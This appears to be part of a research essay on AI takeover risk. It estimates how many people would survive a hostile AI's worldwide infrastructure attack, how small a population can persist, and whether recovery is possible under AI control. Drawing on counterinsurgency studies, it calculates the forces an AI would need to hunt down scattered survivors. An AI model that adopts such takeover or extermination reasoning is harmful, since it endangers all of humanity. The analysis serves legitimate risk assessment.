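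Disorder can shrink a harvest even where farmers use few machines. In *Developing back-up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues cite Liberia during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016. Rice yields fell by 12 percent nationally and by up to 25 percent in the worst-hit districts, largely because people feared infection, though very few Liberians had caught the disease.

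### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

The highest commonly cited estimate of deaths from a long failure of the electricity grid is 90 percent of Americans. People usually credit this figure to the EMP Commission, but it comes from remarks that two of the Commission's members made at hearings. Congress set up the Commission in 2001 to study electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can destroy electrical equipment.

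An early version of this estimate comes from a July 2004 exchange quoted in *Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019), a National Interest article by three advocates of protecting the grid. Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland congressman, suggested that if the country went back a century in technology, its population might shrink by two-thirds. Lowell Wood, a physicist on the Commission, replied that the population in the late nineteenth century had been almost ten times smaller. That was an exaggeration, since the article itself puts the 1882 population at 50 million, about a sixth of what it was when Wood spoke. By his reasoning, the loss would be about 83 percent.

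Wood used the 90 percent figure the following March, according to the transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005). He described a range of what an EMP attack might do to the United States, from a blackout that killed essentially nobody to an attack that "might cause the deaths of 90 percent of its people". Minutes later he gave the Commission's own estimate for a power cut of more than a year, "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more".

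The best-known exchange took place in July 2008 and is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Bartlett had been reading an advance copy of *One Second After*, a novel in which an EMP attack kills 90 percent of Americans within a year, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired the Commission, answered, "We think that is in the correct range." He said the country had no experience of losing its infrastructure, but that 10 percent of the population would be 30 million people, roughly what a rural economy could support. The United States had about that many people in 1860.

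The Commission's written work was more cautious. The passage of its 2008 report that appears in the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* warns that many people may ultimately die, but gives no percentage. In 2017 the Commission wrote of "a large fraction of the American people". Yet Woolsey (2015), a former CIA director who later co-wrote the National Interest article, told the Senate that the Commission had warned that up to 90 percent of people could die. Power Magazine reported that he also told senators of two estimates, the lower of them two-thirds. By then, a worst case and a remark about a novel looked like a research finding.

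Graham and Wood based the 90 percent figure on a comparison between today's population and a past one, not on a model of food, water or disease. The comparison could make the figure too high or too low. The land could have fed more Americans than it did in 1860, since they were still clearing it. But they had horses, mules, ploughs and the skill to use them, and Wood pointed out that modern America lacks the animals. Ninety percent is conceivable for the United States if the power never came back, but nobody has shown that it is the likely outcome.

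The figure is also a poor guide to the rest of the world. Wood told Congress that 3 percent of Americans fed the other 97 percent, whereas in Zimbabwe and Laos more than half the population lives in the countryside, even under the stricter rule. Even if 90 percent of people died in every country, 820 million would still be alive. Graham's method gives a higher number of survivors worldwide, because the world had about a billion people in 1800 and 1.6 billion in 1900, before tractors and factory-made fertiliser were common.

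### Hungry cities and nearby farms

Other people might take farmers' food before the farmers could eat it. Graham thought three days was about right for the food supply of an average American city. When it ran out, millions of people would have strong reason to go to the farms for food.

People fleeing a city would strip the nearby farms of food. If five million people walked out of a city and spread evenly over the land within 50 kilometres, they would add about 640 people per square kilometre, twice the minimum density at which the United Nations classes a place as a town. They would eat the standing crops, then the animals and the seed for next year, and the farmers would starve along with them. Over a radius of 200 kilometres, the same five million would add only about 40 people per square kilometre. But walking that far would take ten days at 20 kilometres a day, and without food or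 clean water many people would die or turn back on the way.

In rich countries, one tank of fuel could take a city family several hundred kilometres, so a farm near a main road in Ohio or northern France is more exposed than its distance from a city suggests. In Chad or the highlands of New Guinea, few people own cars and many villages have no road. Distance gives less protection in Bangladesh, Java or the Ganges plain, where most farmers live within a few days' walk of one of the world's roughly 12,000 cities of 50,000 people or more. A great many small farmers live in these crowded regions, which is a serious objection to any estimate that counts all small farmers as survivors.

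In many famines, people have moved from the countryside to towns and cities. Starving villagers walked to Calcutta during the Bengal famine of 1943, and in the 1840s hungry people in rural Ireland crowded into towns, workhouses and ports. They went where they thought there was food, and governments and merchants kept food in the cities. An attack on infrastructure would remove that reason for going to the cities.

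Better comparisons come from times when a city's own supplies failed. Petrograd lost more than half its people between 1917 and 1920, during revolution and civil war, and many of them went back to the villages their families came from. In the western Netherlands in the winter of 1944–45, city people walked and cycled to farms to trade linen and jewellery for potatoes. Desperate crowds did not destroy the countryside in either case. Russian peasants suffered far more from armed detachments seizing their grain than from people fleeing the cities. The seizures helped cause the famine of 1921–22, which killed around five million people. After an infrastructure attack, armed soldiers or gangs with stored diesel could likewise reach villages that a hungry crowd on foot could not.

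Many city dwellers in Africa and Asia have relatives in the countryside, who might take them in and would need extra workers once the tractors stopped. The city dwellers who fled there would still need food until the next harvest. People who knew nobody and tried to live off the land would mostly fail. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition, whose hundred or more well-equipped men slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did.

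These precedents have limits. The Dutch famine ended within months because the Allies brought food in, and in Russia some kind of government kept working throughout. Peter Pry, who worked for the EMP Commission, told the Senate in 2005 that help from outside the damaged area had kept American blackouts after hurricanes from becoming catastrophes. After a worldwide attack, there would be no undamaged area to send help.

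### Low, middle and high estimates

A rough calculation can estimate how many people would be alive about three years after a permanent, worldwide failure of power, fuel, food supply and piped water, if the AI did nothing more to kill them. It starts with the rural people who mostly feed themselves and counts everyone else as dead. It then reduces their number in proportion to the lost harvest and subtracts deaths from disease, violence and the arrival of people from cities.

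The rural totals come from the worldwide rule, the national definitions and the midpoint between them. The harvest losses are the pre-industrial estimate of 60 percent, the modelled long-run loss for rice, and a smaller loss for farmers who buy very little. The share of rural people who feed themselves and the deaths from disorder are judgements, because no survey or model provides figures for them.

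| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural population | 1.56 billion | 2.5 billion | 3.44 billion |
| Share that mostly feeds itself | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Self-provisioning people | 312 million | 1 billion | 2.06 billion |
| Loss of harvest | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| People the harvest still feeds | 125 million | 650 million | 1.75 billion |
| Deaths from disease, violence and people leaving cities | 60% | 40% | 20% |
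| Survivors | 50 million | 390 million | 1.4 billion |

The middle case starts with a billion self-provisioning people, the bottom of Rodriguez's range. The high case starts with slightly more than the top of her range, and the low case with less than a third of her lowest figure. About 95 percent of humanity dies in the middle case, which leaves about half as many survivors as the 90 percent claim would if it applied to the whole world.

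To see which assumption matters most, we can hold three at their middle values and move the fourth.

| Assumption that changes | Survivors at its low-case value | Survivors at its high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Rural population | 240 million | 540 million |
| Share that mostly feeds itself | 195 million | 585 million |
| Loss of harvest | 240 million | 510 million |
| Deaths from disease, violence and people leaving cities | 260 million | 520 million |

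The share of rural people who feed themselves matters most, because it can triple the estimate, while each of the other inputs can only roughly double it. This partly reflects its wide range, which is justified because nobody knows within a factor of two how many people could live on what they grow. Researchers have already mapped the world's population to the square kilometre and modelled yields field by field. A good survey of how many people could feed themselves would improve the estimate more than another crop model.

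The calculation is also crude because deaths from hunger are not proportional to the harvest lost. A village 35 percent short of food might save nearly everyone by slaughtering its animals and planting cassava, or it might share the food equally until everyone was too weak to farm. The four assumptions are also connected. Violence would probably be worst where harvests fell most, for example, so a bad outcome on one assumption makes bad outcomes on the others more likely. The low case is therefore worth taking seriously, even though it requires all four assumptions to turn out badly.

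Counting everyone outside the self-provisioning group as dead lowers the total. Some commercial farmers would switch to growing their own food, some fishing towns would keep fishing, and some people would live for years on stored grain in places with few others to share it. If one in a hundred people outside the group lived, that would add almost 80 million survivors to the low case and more than double it.

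"Billions" is right only for the early period. Several billion people would probably be alive after the first few weeks, and perhaps for some months where food stocks were large. The calculation leaves only 1.4 billion alive after three years, even with all four hopeful assumptions. The total would reach two billion only if about one in ten of the people counted as dead for lack of their own food also survived, perhaps through the kind of organised response that Cole and colleagues think possible.

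"Tens of millions" is a sensible minimum. Rodriguez arrives at a similar number for a different scenario, in which a disaster kills half of humanity but leaves buildings and roads undamaged. She expects several tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely if civilisation then collapses, partly because she thinks at least a tenth of the remaining subsistence farmers, more than 50 million people, would still have the land, skills and supplies they needed. Her survivors would have the advantage of sharing the world's food stocks among half as many people.

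The best-supported estimate is that hundreds of millions of people would survive. It follows from middle values for all four assumptions, and it still holds if any one of them is set to its pessimistic value. The middle estimate would fall below ten million only if disease, violence and newcomers killed more than 98 percent of the people whose harvests could still feed them. This would have to happen across thousands of districts that have little contact with one another. No famine or civil war has killed that large a share of such people across a whole country. The first premise of the argument from dispersal therefore looks sound, and even 50 million survivors would be far more than the species needs to continue.

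Most survivors would live in sub-Saharan Africa and in the poorer and hillier parts of Asia, with very few in North America or Western Europe. Their number also depends on when the attack comes. The United Nations expects the world's rural population to peak in the 2040s, with nearly all the growth until then in sub-Saharan Africa. If small farmers there come to rely on bought seed, fertiliser and pumps, as farmers in much of Asia already do, an attack in 2060 could leave fewer survivors than one today, even if the rural population were the same size.

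## How few survivors are enough, and for what

In Michael Vermeer's example, a disease that kills 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about as many people alive as live in San Francisco. The argument from dispersal relies heavily on this kind of arithmetic. The table assumes a starting population of 8.2 billion and also shows how much land outside Antarctica each survivor would have if they spread out evenly.

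| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Land per survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million | 1.6 km² |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | 16 km² |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 160 km² |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | 1,600 km² |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 16,000 km² |

Each extra nine in the percentage killed means killing nine-tenths of the people still alive. To get from 99 to 99.9 percent, an AI would have to kill about 74 million people. To get from 99.9999 percent to everyone, it would have to kill only 8,200, but each of them might be alone in an area half the size of Belgium. An infrastructure attack by itself probably wouldn't reach even the first row, since the middle estimate is 390 million survivors.

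How many survivors are enough depends on what they need to do. Sustaining a population for many generations takes far fewer people than running a steel industry, and survivors could do both without ever taking the world back from an AI.

### How small populations die out

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with a good chance of lasting many generations. In 1981 the biologist Mark Shaffer set the standard at a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. He admitted that the numbers were arbitrary (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011, *Minimum viable populations*). Later studies mostly settled for a 95 percent chance over 50 to 100 years, a standard that a group could easily meet while failing Shaffer's.

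Inbreeding is the best-known danger. Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that do little damage unless a child gets the same one from both parents. In a small group most possible partners are relatives, so this happens more often and more children die young. A population loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its genetic variety each generation, where N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose variety at the same rate. The loss is 1 percent per generation when N is 50 and 0.1 percent when N is 500.

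In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed a minimum effective population of 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep the ability to adapt. Some geneticists now want to double both figures and others defend the originals, according to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters in Wales and England. The actual number of people has to be larger than the effective population, partly because some people have no children and others have many. If it is ten times larger, a common average across species, Franklin's minimums would become 500 and 5,000 people.

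Tiny groups are the most vulnerable to bad luck. If a band has only five babies over a few years, there is a one in 16 chance that all are the same sex. With 20 babies, the chance is about one in half a million.

Low numbers can also reduce the birth rate, which ecologists call an Allee effect. People struggle to find partners, and parents have fewer neighbours to help with hunting or childcare. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled Neanderthals with birth and death rates taken from modern humans. In their model, the share of women who give birth in a year is

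E = p₀ × N / (N + A)

where N is now the actual population, p₀ is 33 percent (one birth every three years) and A sets how strongly low numbers reduce births. Over 10,000 simulated years, inbreeding alone endangered only groups of about 50. The Allee effect was far more dangerous. With A at 301, women in a population of 1,000 gave birth every four years instead of every three, and the population died out in all ten runs. The decline feeds on itself, because with the same A a group of 100 would have one birth per woman every 12 years. But nobody has measured A for humans, and some real hunter-gatherers have births four or five years apart and persist.

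Local disasters are a separate danger. A flood, a failed harvest or a feud can destroy a village however healthy its genes are.

### Estimates for humans

Some estimates of the smallest viable population come from plans for starships, whose crews would have to last for generations without newcomers. Marin and Beluffi, in *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel* (2018), simulated a crew that chose its pairings to limit inbreeding, and compared their result with earlier ones by Moore and Smith.

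Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul*, studied a case closer to scattered survivors. Sahul was the single landmass that Australia and New Guinea formed when seas were lower. The team used hunter-gatherer birth and death rates, added random catastrophes, and estimated how many founders would keep the risk of near-extinction to about 10 percent. For other species, Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, gathered three decades of estimates and adjusted them to a common standard.

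| Source | Minimum population | What the number is for |
|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | A starship crew with carefully planned pairings |
| Moore | 150–180 | A starship crew in fixed couples, with a short period for having children |
| Rodriguez | 100–1,000 | Enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | 1,300–1,550 | Hunter-gatherers with about a 10% chance of falling below 50 people in 100 generations |
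| Traill and colleagues | 4,169 | The median of 212 species, for a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | A starship crew that keeps as much genetic diversity as possible |

The highest number is about 450 times the lowest, largely because the studies set different requirements. In the formula that Traill, Bradshaw and Brook used to adjust their estimates, requiring a 99 percent chance of survival instead of 95 percent multiplies the minimum population by about 2.5. Including inbreeding multiplies it by 3.4, and including catastrophes by 1.5. Together, these three choices turn a minimum of 300 into almost 4,000.

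Even so, the underlying model explained only about 6 percent of the variation between estimates, so most of it must come from other factors, such as the species and its surroundings. Traill, Brook and colleagues, in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world*, concluded that populations generally need thousands of individuals, not hundreds. Flather and colleagues objected to treating 5,000 as a rule for every species. They re-examined estimates for 102 vertebrates and found that the plausible range excluded 5,000 in about 60 percent of cases. The ranges went as low as 425 and as high as 54,712.

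For people living off the land, a minimum in the low thousands seems most defensible, and it matches Vermeer's "few thousand" in Scientific American. Marin and Beluffi call their figure of 98 a lower limit, and it depends on closer planning of who has children with whom than frightened villagers are likely to accept.

### Small populations that lasted

In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific with six Tahitian men, 18 Tahitian women and a baby girl, according to *Mutiny on the Bounty*, a genetic study of their descendants. The group of 34 was about a third of the lowest estimate in the table. Violence and illness had killed all but one of the men by 1808, but the women and children lived on. The community later moved to Norfolk Island, where about 80 percent of permanent residents still had *Bounty* ancestry when researchers studied migraine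 there. *Variants in the human potassium channel gene (KCNN3) are associated with migraine* reports that 25.7 percent of the people examined had migraine, about twice the usual rate. Inherited illness made life harder for the islanders, but their population survived.

Larger groups have lasted much longer. The Faroe Islands had about 4,000 people from 1320 to 1820 and have about 50,000 now, according to *SNP heterozygosity, relatedness and inbreeding of whole genomes from the isolated population*. The Faroese survived those five centuries with fewer than 5,000 people, the threshold below which *Living on the edge*, another model of the Neanderthals, counts any population as extinct.

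Ships visited the Faroes and Pitcairn, so neither was fully cut off. Tasmania is a better test of isolation. Rising seas separated it from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and a population of probably several thousand lived there without known outside contact until Europeans came.

Genetic evidence suggests that many human populations began with few founders. Rodriguez notes that ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though those founders lived among much larger populations. Some island groups in Papua New Guinea, the Philippines and Taiwan passed through bottlenecks five to ten times as intense, according to *Reconstructing the history of founder events using genome-wide patterns of allele sharing*.

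These cases show that a few dozen founders can be enough, but they include only groups that survived, because groups that die out leave no descendants for geneticists to study. Polynesians settled Norfolk Island centuries before the *Bounty* families and soon abandoned it. Norse Greenland had perhaps 2,500 people and lasted more than 400 years before it disappeared in the fifteenth century, so even a population of a few thousand is not always safe.

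### The same total in one place or a thousand

Suppose 50,000 people survive. If they all live in one region, they have plenty of partners and can trade and specialise, but one drought, epidemic or war could reach all of them. If they live in a thousand groups of 50 that never meet, no local disaster can kill more than a few groups, but every group is small enough that inbreeding and bad luck could wipe it out. Age and sex also matter, since survivors with few women under 40 would have poor prospects in either case.

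If each of a thousand groups independently has the same chance p of dying out, the chance that they all do is p¹⁰⁰⁰. That is about one in 23,000 when p is 99 percent, 37 percent when p is 99.9 percent, and 90 percent when p is 99.99 percent. Scattering therefore protects very well for a few generations, but it may fail over many centuries, because an isolated group of 50 will almost certainly die out eventually.

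Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans could have hastened the end of the Neanderthals without fighting them or taking their food, by settling between Neanderthal groups and making it harder for them to mix. An AI whose roads, mines or patrols separated villages might do the same to human survivors without trying to.

Occasional contact between groups of survivors would help a great deal. In the Sahul model, the risk was about 10 percent whether 1,300 people arrived at once or in groups of about 130 every 70 years for seven centuries. Villages that exchanged people once in a lifetime might get much of the benefit of a large population while staying too far apart for one disaster to kill everyone.

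### Rodriguez's turning point

Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even before counting further damage to the climate or infrastructure. If 800,000 people survived with damaged infrastructure and a temporary change in climate, she thinks extinction would still be "fairly unlikely", although she expects natural shocks to reduce the population to tens of thousands.

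Much of Rodriguez's reasoning depends on scattered groups surviving or dying out independently of one another. If 800,000 people lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be about one in 3,000. If they lived in 80 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction would be 45 percent, but she thinks 99 percent is far too pessimistic for groups that size. If each group's chance of dying out were 90 percent, the most she would accept, the chance of extinction would be about one in 5,000.

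Working backwards from her method shows why the turning point comes where it does. For survivors in groups of 1,000, the table shows how likely each group must be to die out for the overall chance of human extinction to be 50%.

| Survivors | Groups | Each group's chance of dying out |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 80 × 10 = 800 | 99.91% |
| 80,000 | 80 | 99.1% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 91.7% |

With 800 groups, a one in 1,000 chance of success for each is nearly enough to save the species, but with only eight, each needs a chance of about one in 12.

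Rodriguez gives other reasons for optimism. The survivors would inherit far more food and tools than they could use before the food spoiled and the tools rusted. Small bands could also find one another. If 800,000 survivors formed bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another, and cities, rivers and roads would draw people to the same places. She adds that a population below the viable minimum is more likely to die out, but not certain to.

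Her main doubts are that she may have underestimated natural shocks and that groups might avoid each other for decades for fear of disease. She spent only about an hour on each subject and calls the work a first step. David Denkenberger, an expert on food in disasters whom she cites in support, commented that he doesn't expect extinction even in extreme cases but thinks its probability is "non-negligible".

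Humans' long survival supports her view of natural shocks. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed, that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. For much of that time there were far fewer people than now.

Rodriguez's analysis is harder to apply to a hostile AI, because it leaves out second catastrophes and looks only about a generation ahead. Suppose there are n groups, c is the chance that some common cause kills them all, and p is the chance that any one group otherwise dies out independently. The chance of extinction is then c + (1 − c)pⁿ, which stays at or above c however many groups there are. An AI that kept searching for survivors would be a common cause, so her turning point is a reasonable guide for survivors left alone but too optimistic for survivors under attack.

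### Rebuilding industry

Survivors need partners, food and luck to keep the species going, but to sustain industry they also need specialists. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* notes that earlier research on small colonies had considered genetics and social adaptation but neglected engineering and labour. A village of 500 can support a blacksmith, but it cannot spare people to mine ore, smelt copper, blow glass and train doctors while everyone else grows the food.

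Britain had around seven million people and traded across oceans when its engineers built the first practical steam engines. A group of 5,000 survivors growing at 1 percent a year would need almost 700 years to number five million. At 0.37 percent, the rate in Bradshaw and colleagues' basic model of hunter-gatherers, they would need nearly 1,900.

A small population may lose skills it already has. When Europeans reached Tasmania, its people used fewer kinds of tools than their neighbours on the mainland. Some anthropologists blame the small population, while others think the missing tools were not worth making there.

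Survivors would have books, scrap metal and the knowledge that electricity works, but people have already burned most of the easily reached coal and oil. Nobody has a well-supported estimate of the minimum population needed to rebuild industry. Several million people who traded widely would have a plausible chance, if the AI let them try. A few thousand would first have to survive for centuries.

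### Parfit's comparison and existential catastrophe

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. If 1 percent survive, their descendants could have nearly all of that future.

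Someone who cares mainly about people already alive can reasonably disagree with Parfit, because the last 1 percent adds only 82 million deaths to more than eight billion. His view also depends on what the survivors can do later. In his example, no enemy remains after the war to hold them back. If an AI kept the survivors poor and powerless forever, most of the future that made them so important to him would already be lost.

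The main definitions of existential catastrophe include outcomes that some people survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including collapses and dystopias from which people can never recover.

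If an AI killed every human and survived, intelligent life from Earth would not be extinct by Bostrom's wording, because the AI is itself a kind of intelligence that began on Earth. The event would still be an existential catastrophe if the AI's future was worth little.

### Survival under a hostile AI

Survivors would not regain control through numbers alone. The AI would already have beaten eight billion people who had armies, factories and laboratories, so a few hundred million farmers would be very unlikely to overpower it. They would need it to break down, leave, change its aims or fight another AI.

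The hopeful view is that one of these things would eventually happen. If the AI had a one in 1,000 chance of losing control in any century, the chance that it would do so within 100,000 years would be 63 percent. Humans have already existed for longer than that. Recovery would be possible only if some people survived, and on Parfit's reasoning even a small chance of regaining such a long future is worth a great deal. The survivors' lives would also have value, even if they never recovered.

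The opposite view is that an AI's control would become more secure with time. It could copy itself, repair its machines and learn from each failure, so its risk of losing control might shrink every century and stay small in total. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that people who lost control would probably never regain it, even over billions of years. The AI could use that time to consume the resources they would need to rebuild. The lives of the survivors and their descendants would make up for only a small part of what was lost. A steady population of 5,000, living 50 years each, would produce 100 million lives in a million years, far fewer than are alive today.

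Neither side has much evidence about how long an AI could hold power. The hopeful calculation assumes that the AI faces a constant risk of failure, which nobody has measured, and the claim that its control would last for billions of years is just as speculative. But the pessimists need only show that survivors are very unlikely to outlast the AI's control and then rebuild. A few thousand people in remote valleys could be enough to prevent extinction, but preventing an existential catastrophe would also require that they or their descendants have a real chance of getting free of the AI.

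## What counterinsurgency shows about reaching scattered people

The third premise of the argument from dispersal is that an AI would need a separate effort, requiring substantial resources, to kill the people an infrastructure attack had missed. Nobody has attempted this worldwide, but governments have long tried to reach armed people in mountains, forests and distant villages. An insurgency is a long violent campaign by a group too weak to face the government's army openly, so its members strike in small bands and then hide. Counterinsurgency is the government's attempt to defeat them.

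Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, counted 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median civil war lasted about six years, compared with less than three months for the median war between states. Many of the rebel forces had only a few hundred or a few thousand active members. Fearon and Laitin argue that even a weak government could destroy such a force fairly easily if it knew who the rebels were and how to find them.

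### Finding rebels and telling them from farmers

Military searches for scattered insurgents usually fail. Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. In one month of 1964, 72,794 operations led to 406 contacts, or about one in 180.

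Soldiers who find people may still be unable to tell rebels from civilians, which Kalyvas calls the identification problem. A Pakistani officer who served in Bangladesh recalled that a rebel could throw his gun into a field and start working like an innocent farmer. When a journalist asked an Indian officer in Kashmir why the government kept half a million men there if so few militants were left, he answered that nobody knew who the militants were. Peru spent more than $10 million in 1965 to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas, or roughly $100,000 per guerrilla.

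Armies that solve these problems mostly rely on informers. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to the Germans' own efforts. But villagers rarely inform on rebels who will be back after dark unless the soldiers are staying too. Kalyvas concludes that people collaborate with whichever side controls the area where they live, and that control requires a constant armed presence. When the South Vietnamese government lost its village posts, it also lost the intelligence its larger units needed to act.

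This is why areas an army has cleared do not stay cleared. In the German-occupied Soviet Union, troops entered many districts only to collect food or forced labourers, and partisans moved in between visits. American forces in Iraq were so short of soldiers that some units logged patrols they never made.

### Rough country and the people who choose it

Fearon and Laitin write that rebels are favoured by rough ground with few roads, far from the centres of state power, where they know the local people better than the government does. Kalyvas finds the same pattern within countries. Governments tend to hold the towns and plains and rebels the back country, even when the people there dislike or hate them. Guerrillas have also hidden in places without mountains, such as the swamps of Belarus, the rice fields of the Mekong Delta and the small hedged fields of western France.

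Some peoples may have settled in such places on purpose. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott describes the highlands that run from Vietnam to north-east India, an area of about 2.5 million square kilometres with some 100 million people. He argues that for two thousand years many of their ancestors moved uphill to escape taxes, conscription and slavery in the valley kingdoms, and farmed in ways that kept them out of reach. Wet rice ripens all at once in open fields, where an army can seize or burn it. Cassava, taro and sweet potatoes ripen underground, and farmers can leave some of them there for a year or more and dig them up as needed. Families who grew root crops on small, shifting plots could also split up and leave at short notice.

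Critics reply that people in the hills may have farmed this way simply because it suited the terrain. Carter, Shaver and Wright give Scott some support in *Places to hide*, arguing that rugged terrain helped more distinct ethnic groups develop and survive. But Scott thought his account stopped applying after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the highlands. An AI would have those technologies, except any that its own attack had destroyed.

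Most survivors of an infrastructure attack would also be unlike Scott's hill peoples, at least at first. They would be villagers growing grain in open fields, in places shown on every map. They could scatter and switch to root crops, but cassava takes most of a year to grow, so they would need warning and food in the meantime.

How much rough country helps insurgents is disputed. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005 and found that altitude made no measurable difference to who won. Neither did distance from the capital, at least after 1917. These findings are compatible with Fearon and Laitin's, which concern where civil wars break out rather than how they end. Mountains may help rebels start a war without helping them win it. Average altitude is also a crude measure of places to hide, because it doesn't account for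 swamps or forests.

Distance limits an army's supplies as well as its information. Until the First World War, armies took or bought most of their food and fodder from the people around them. Modern forces need fuel, ammunition and spare parts that villages can't provide, so they depend on long supply lines that they have to guard. Even the railways that some colonial armies used after 1870 tied down soldiers along the track. Lyall and Wilson found that those armies did somewhat worse than armies without railways.

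### Twenty soldiers for every thousand people

The force ratio is the number of troops or police per 1,000 inhabitants in the area to be controlled. Planners count inhabitants rather than rebels because most of the force spends its time guarding and checking on the population rather than pursuing rebels. Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) compares the ratios that governments had used. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a billion survivors.

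| Operation | Troops and police per 1,000 people | Force needed for one billion people |
|---|---|---|
| American constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 2.2 million |
| India against Sikh militants in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 5.7 million |
| United States in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 6.6 million |
| Britain in Malaya, 1952 | 20 | 20 million |
| Britain in Northern Ireland | 20 | 20 million |

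The American constabulary had a much easier job than the British forces in Malaya, because it kept order among people whose government had already surrendered. It had about as many members per resident as the police in the United States have today. In Malaya, Britain had 40,000 regular soldiers and 71,100 police and constables for 5.5 million people, or about 20 per 1,000. Including the part-time Home Guard of 210,000 would raise the ratio to nearly 60 per 1,000, though some of the Home Guard had no weapons.

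Quinlivan offered these cases as illustrations and warned that a large enough force does not guarantee success. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual nevertheless reported that many people consider 20 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents the minimum.

Twenty million is roughly the number of people on active duty in the world's armed forces, or about three-quarters of the total including paramilitary forces. Human soldiers also need rest and training between tours. By Quinlivan's figures, an army that keeps a third of its soldiers deployed on six-month tours can give each soldier only a year at home between tours, so keeping 20 million in the field at that pace would take an army of 60 million.

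The estimates of how many people would survive an infrastructure attack give a wide range of forces at the same ratio.

| Survivors | Force at 20 per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.4 billion (high estimate) | 28 million |
| 390 million (middle estimate) | 7.8 million |
| 50 million (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 8,200 (one person in a million) | 164 |

The last row shows that the ratio doesn't suit this problem. It implies that 164 soldiers could deal with the last 8,200 people on Earth, although each soldier would have to cover an area the size of Turkey. Force ratios come from places where people lived close together and the government knew where most of them were. The ratio requires fewer soldiers as survivors die, even though the area to search stays the same.

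A ratio based on area gives a very different answer. Malaya covers about 132,000 square kilometres, so the British had 0.84 troops and police per square kilometre. Matching that density across all land outside Antarctica would take about 110 million. The early stages would need fewer, because controlling towns doesn't require garrisoning the empty desert between them. Area may be the better guide for reaching the last few thousand people, since they would go to empty land.

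### Do more soldiers help?

In 2011 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants on 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant did slightly better, but he found no threshold, at 20 or anywhere else, that separated success from failure, and many governments won with far fewer than 20.

Other researchers find a stronger effect when they count troops per insurgent. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War and found that governments nearly always won when they outnumbered insurgents by more than ten to one. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, concludes that recent studies generally agree that more manpower goes with better results. Neither measure applies easily to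 extermination. If every survivor counted as an insurgent, outnumbering even 50 million people by ten to one would take 500 million soldiers.

Lyall and Wilson thought the kind of army mattered more. They studied 286 wars in which rebels used guerrilla methods and at least 1,000 people died in battle, including at least 100 on each side. Before the First World War, great powers won 81 percent of these wars and other states won 80 percent. Afterwards, great powers won 40 percent and other states 33 percent, counting draws as losses.

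Lyall and Wilson think this happened because armies replaced men with machines. Soldiers who had to get their food from villagers also learned the local languages and feuds, and could tell whom to punish and whom to pay. Soldiers who arrive in armoured vehicles and sleep on a large base learn much less. In wars since 1918, the estimated chance of winning was half as high for the most mechanised quarter of armies as for the least mechanised, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 7 to 89 percent. After 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, and the rest won 41 of 103. Some of that difference may be because governments send helicopters to wars they are already finding difficult, although the result held when Lyall and Wilson allowed for foreign support, occupation and several other factors.

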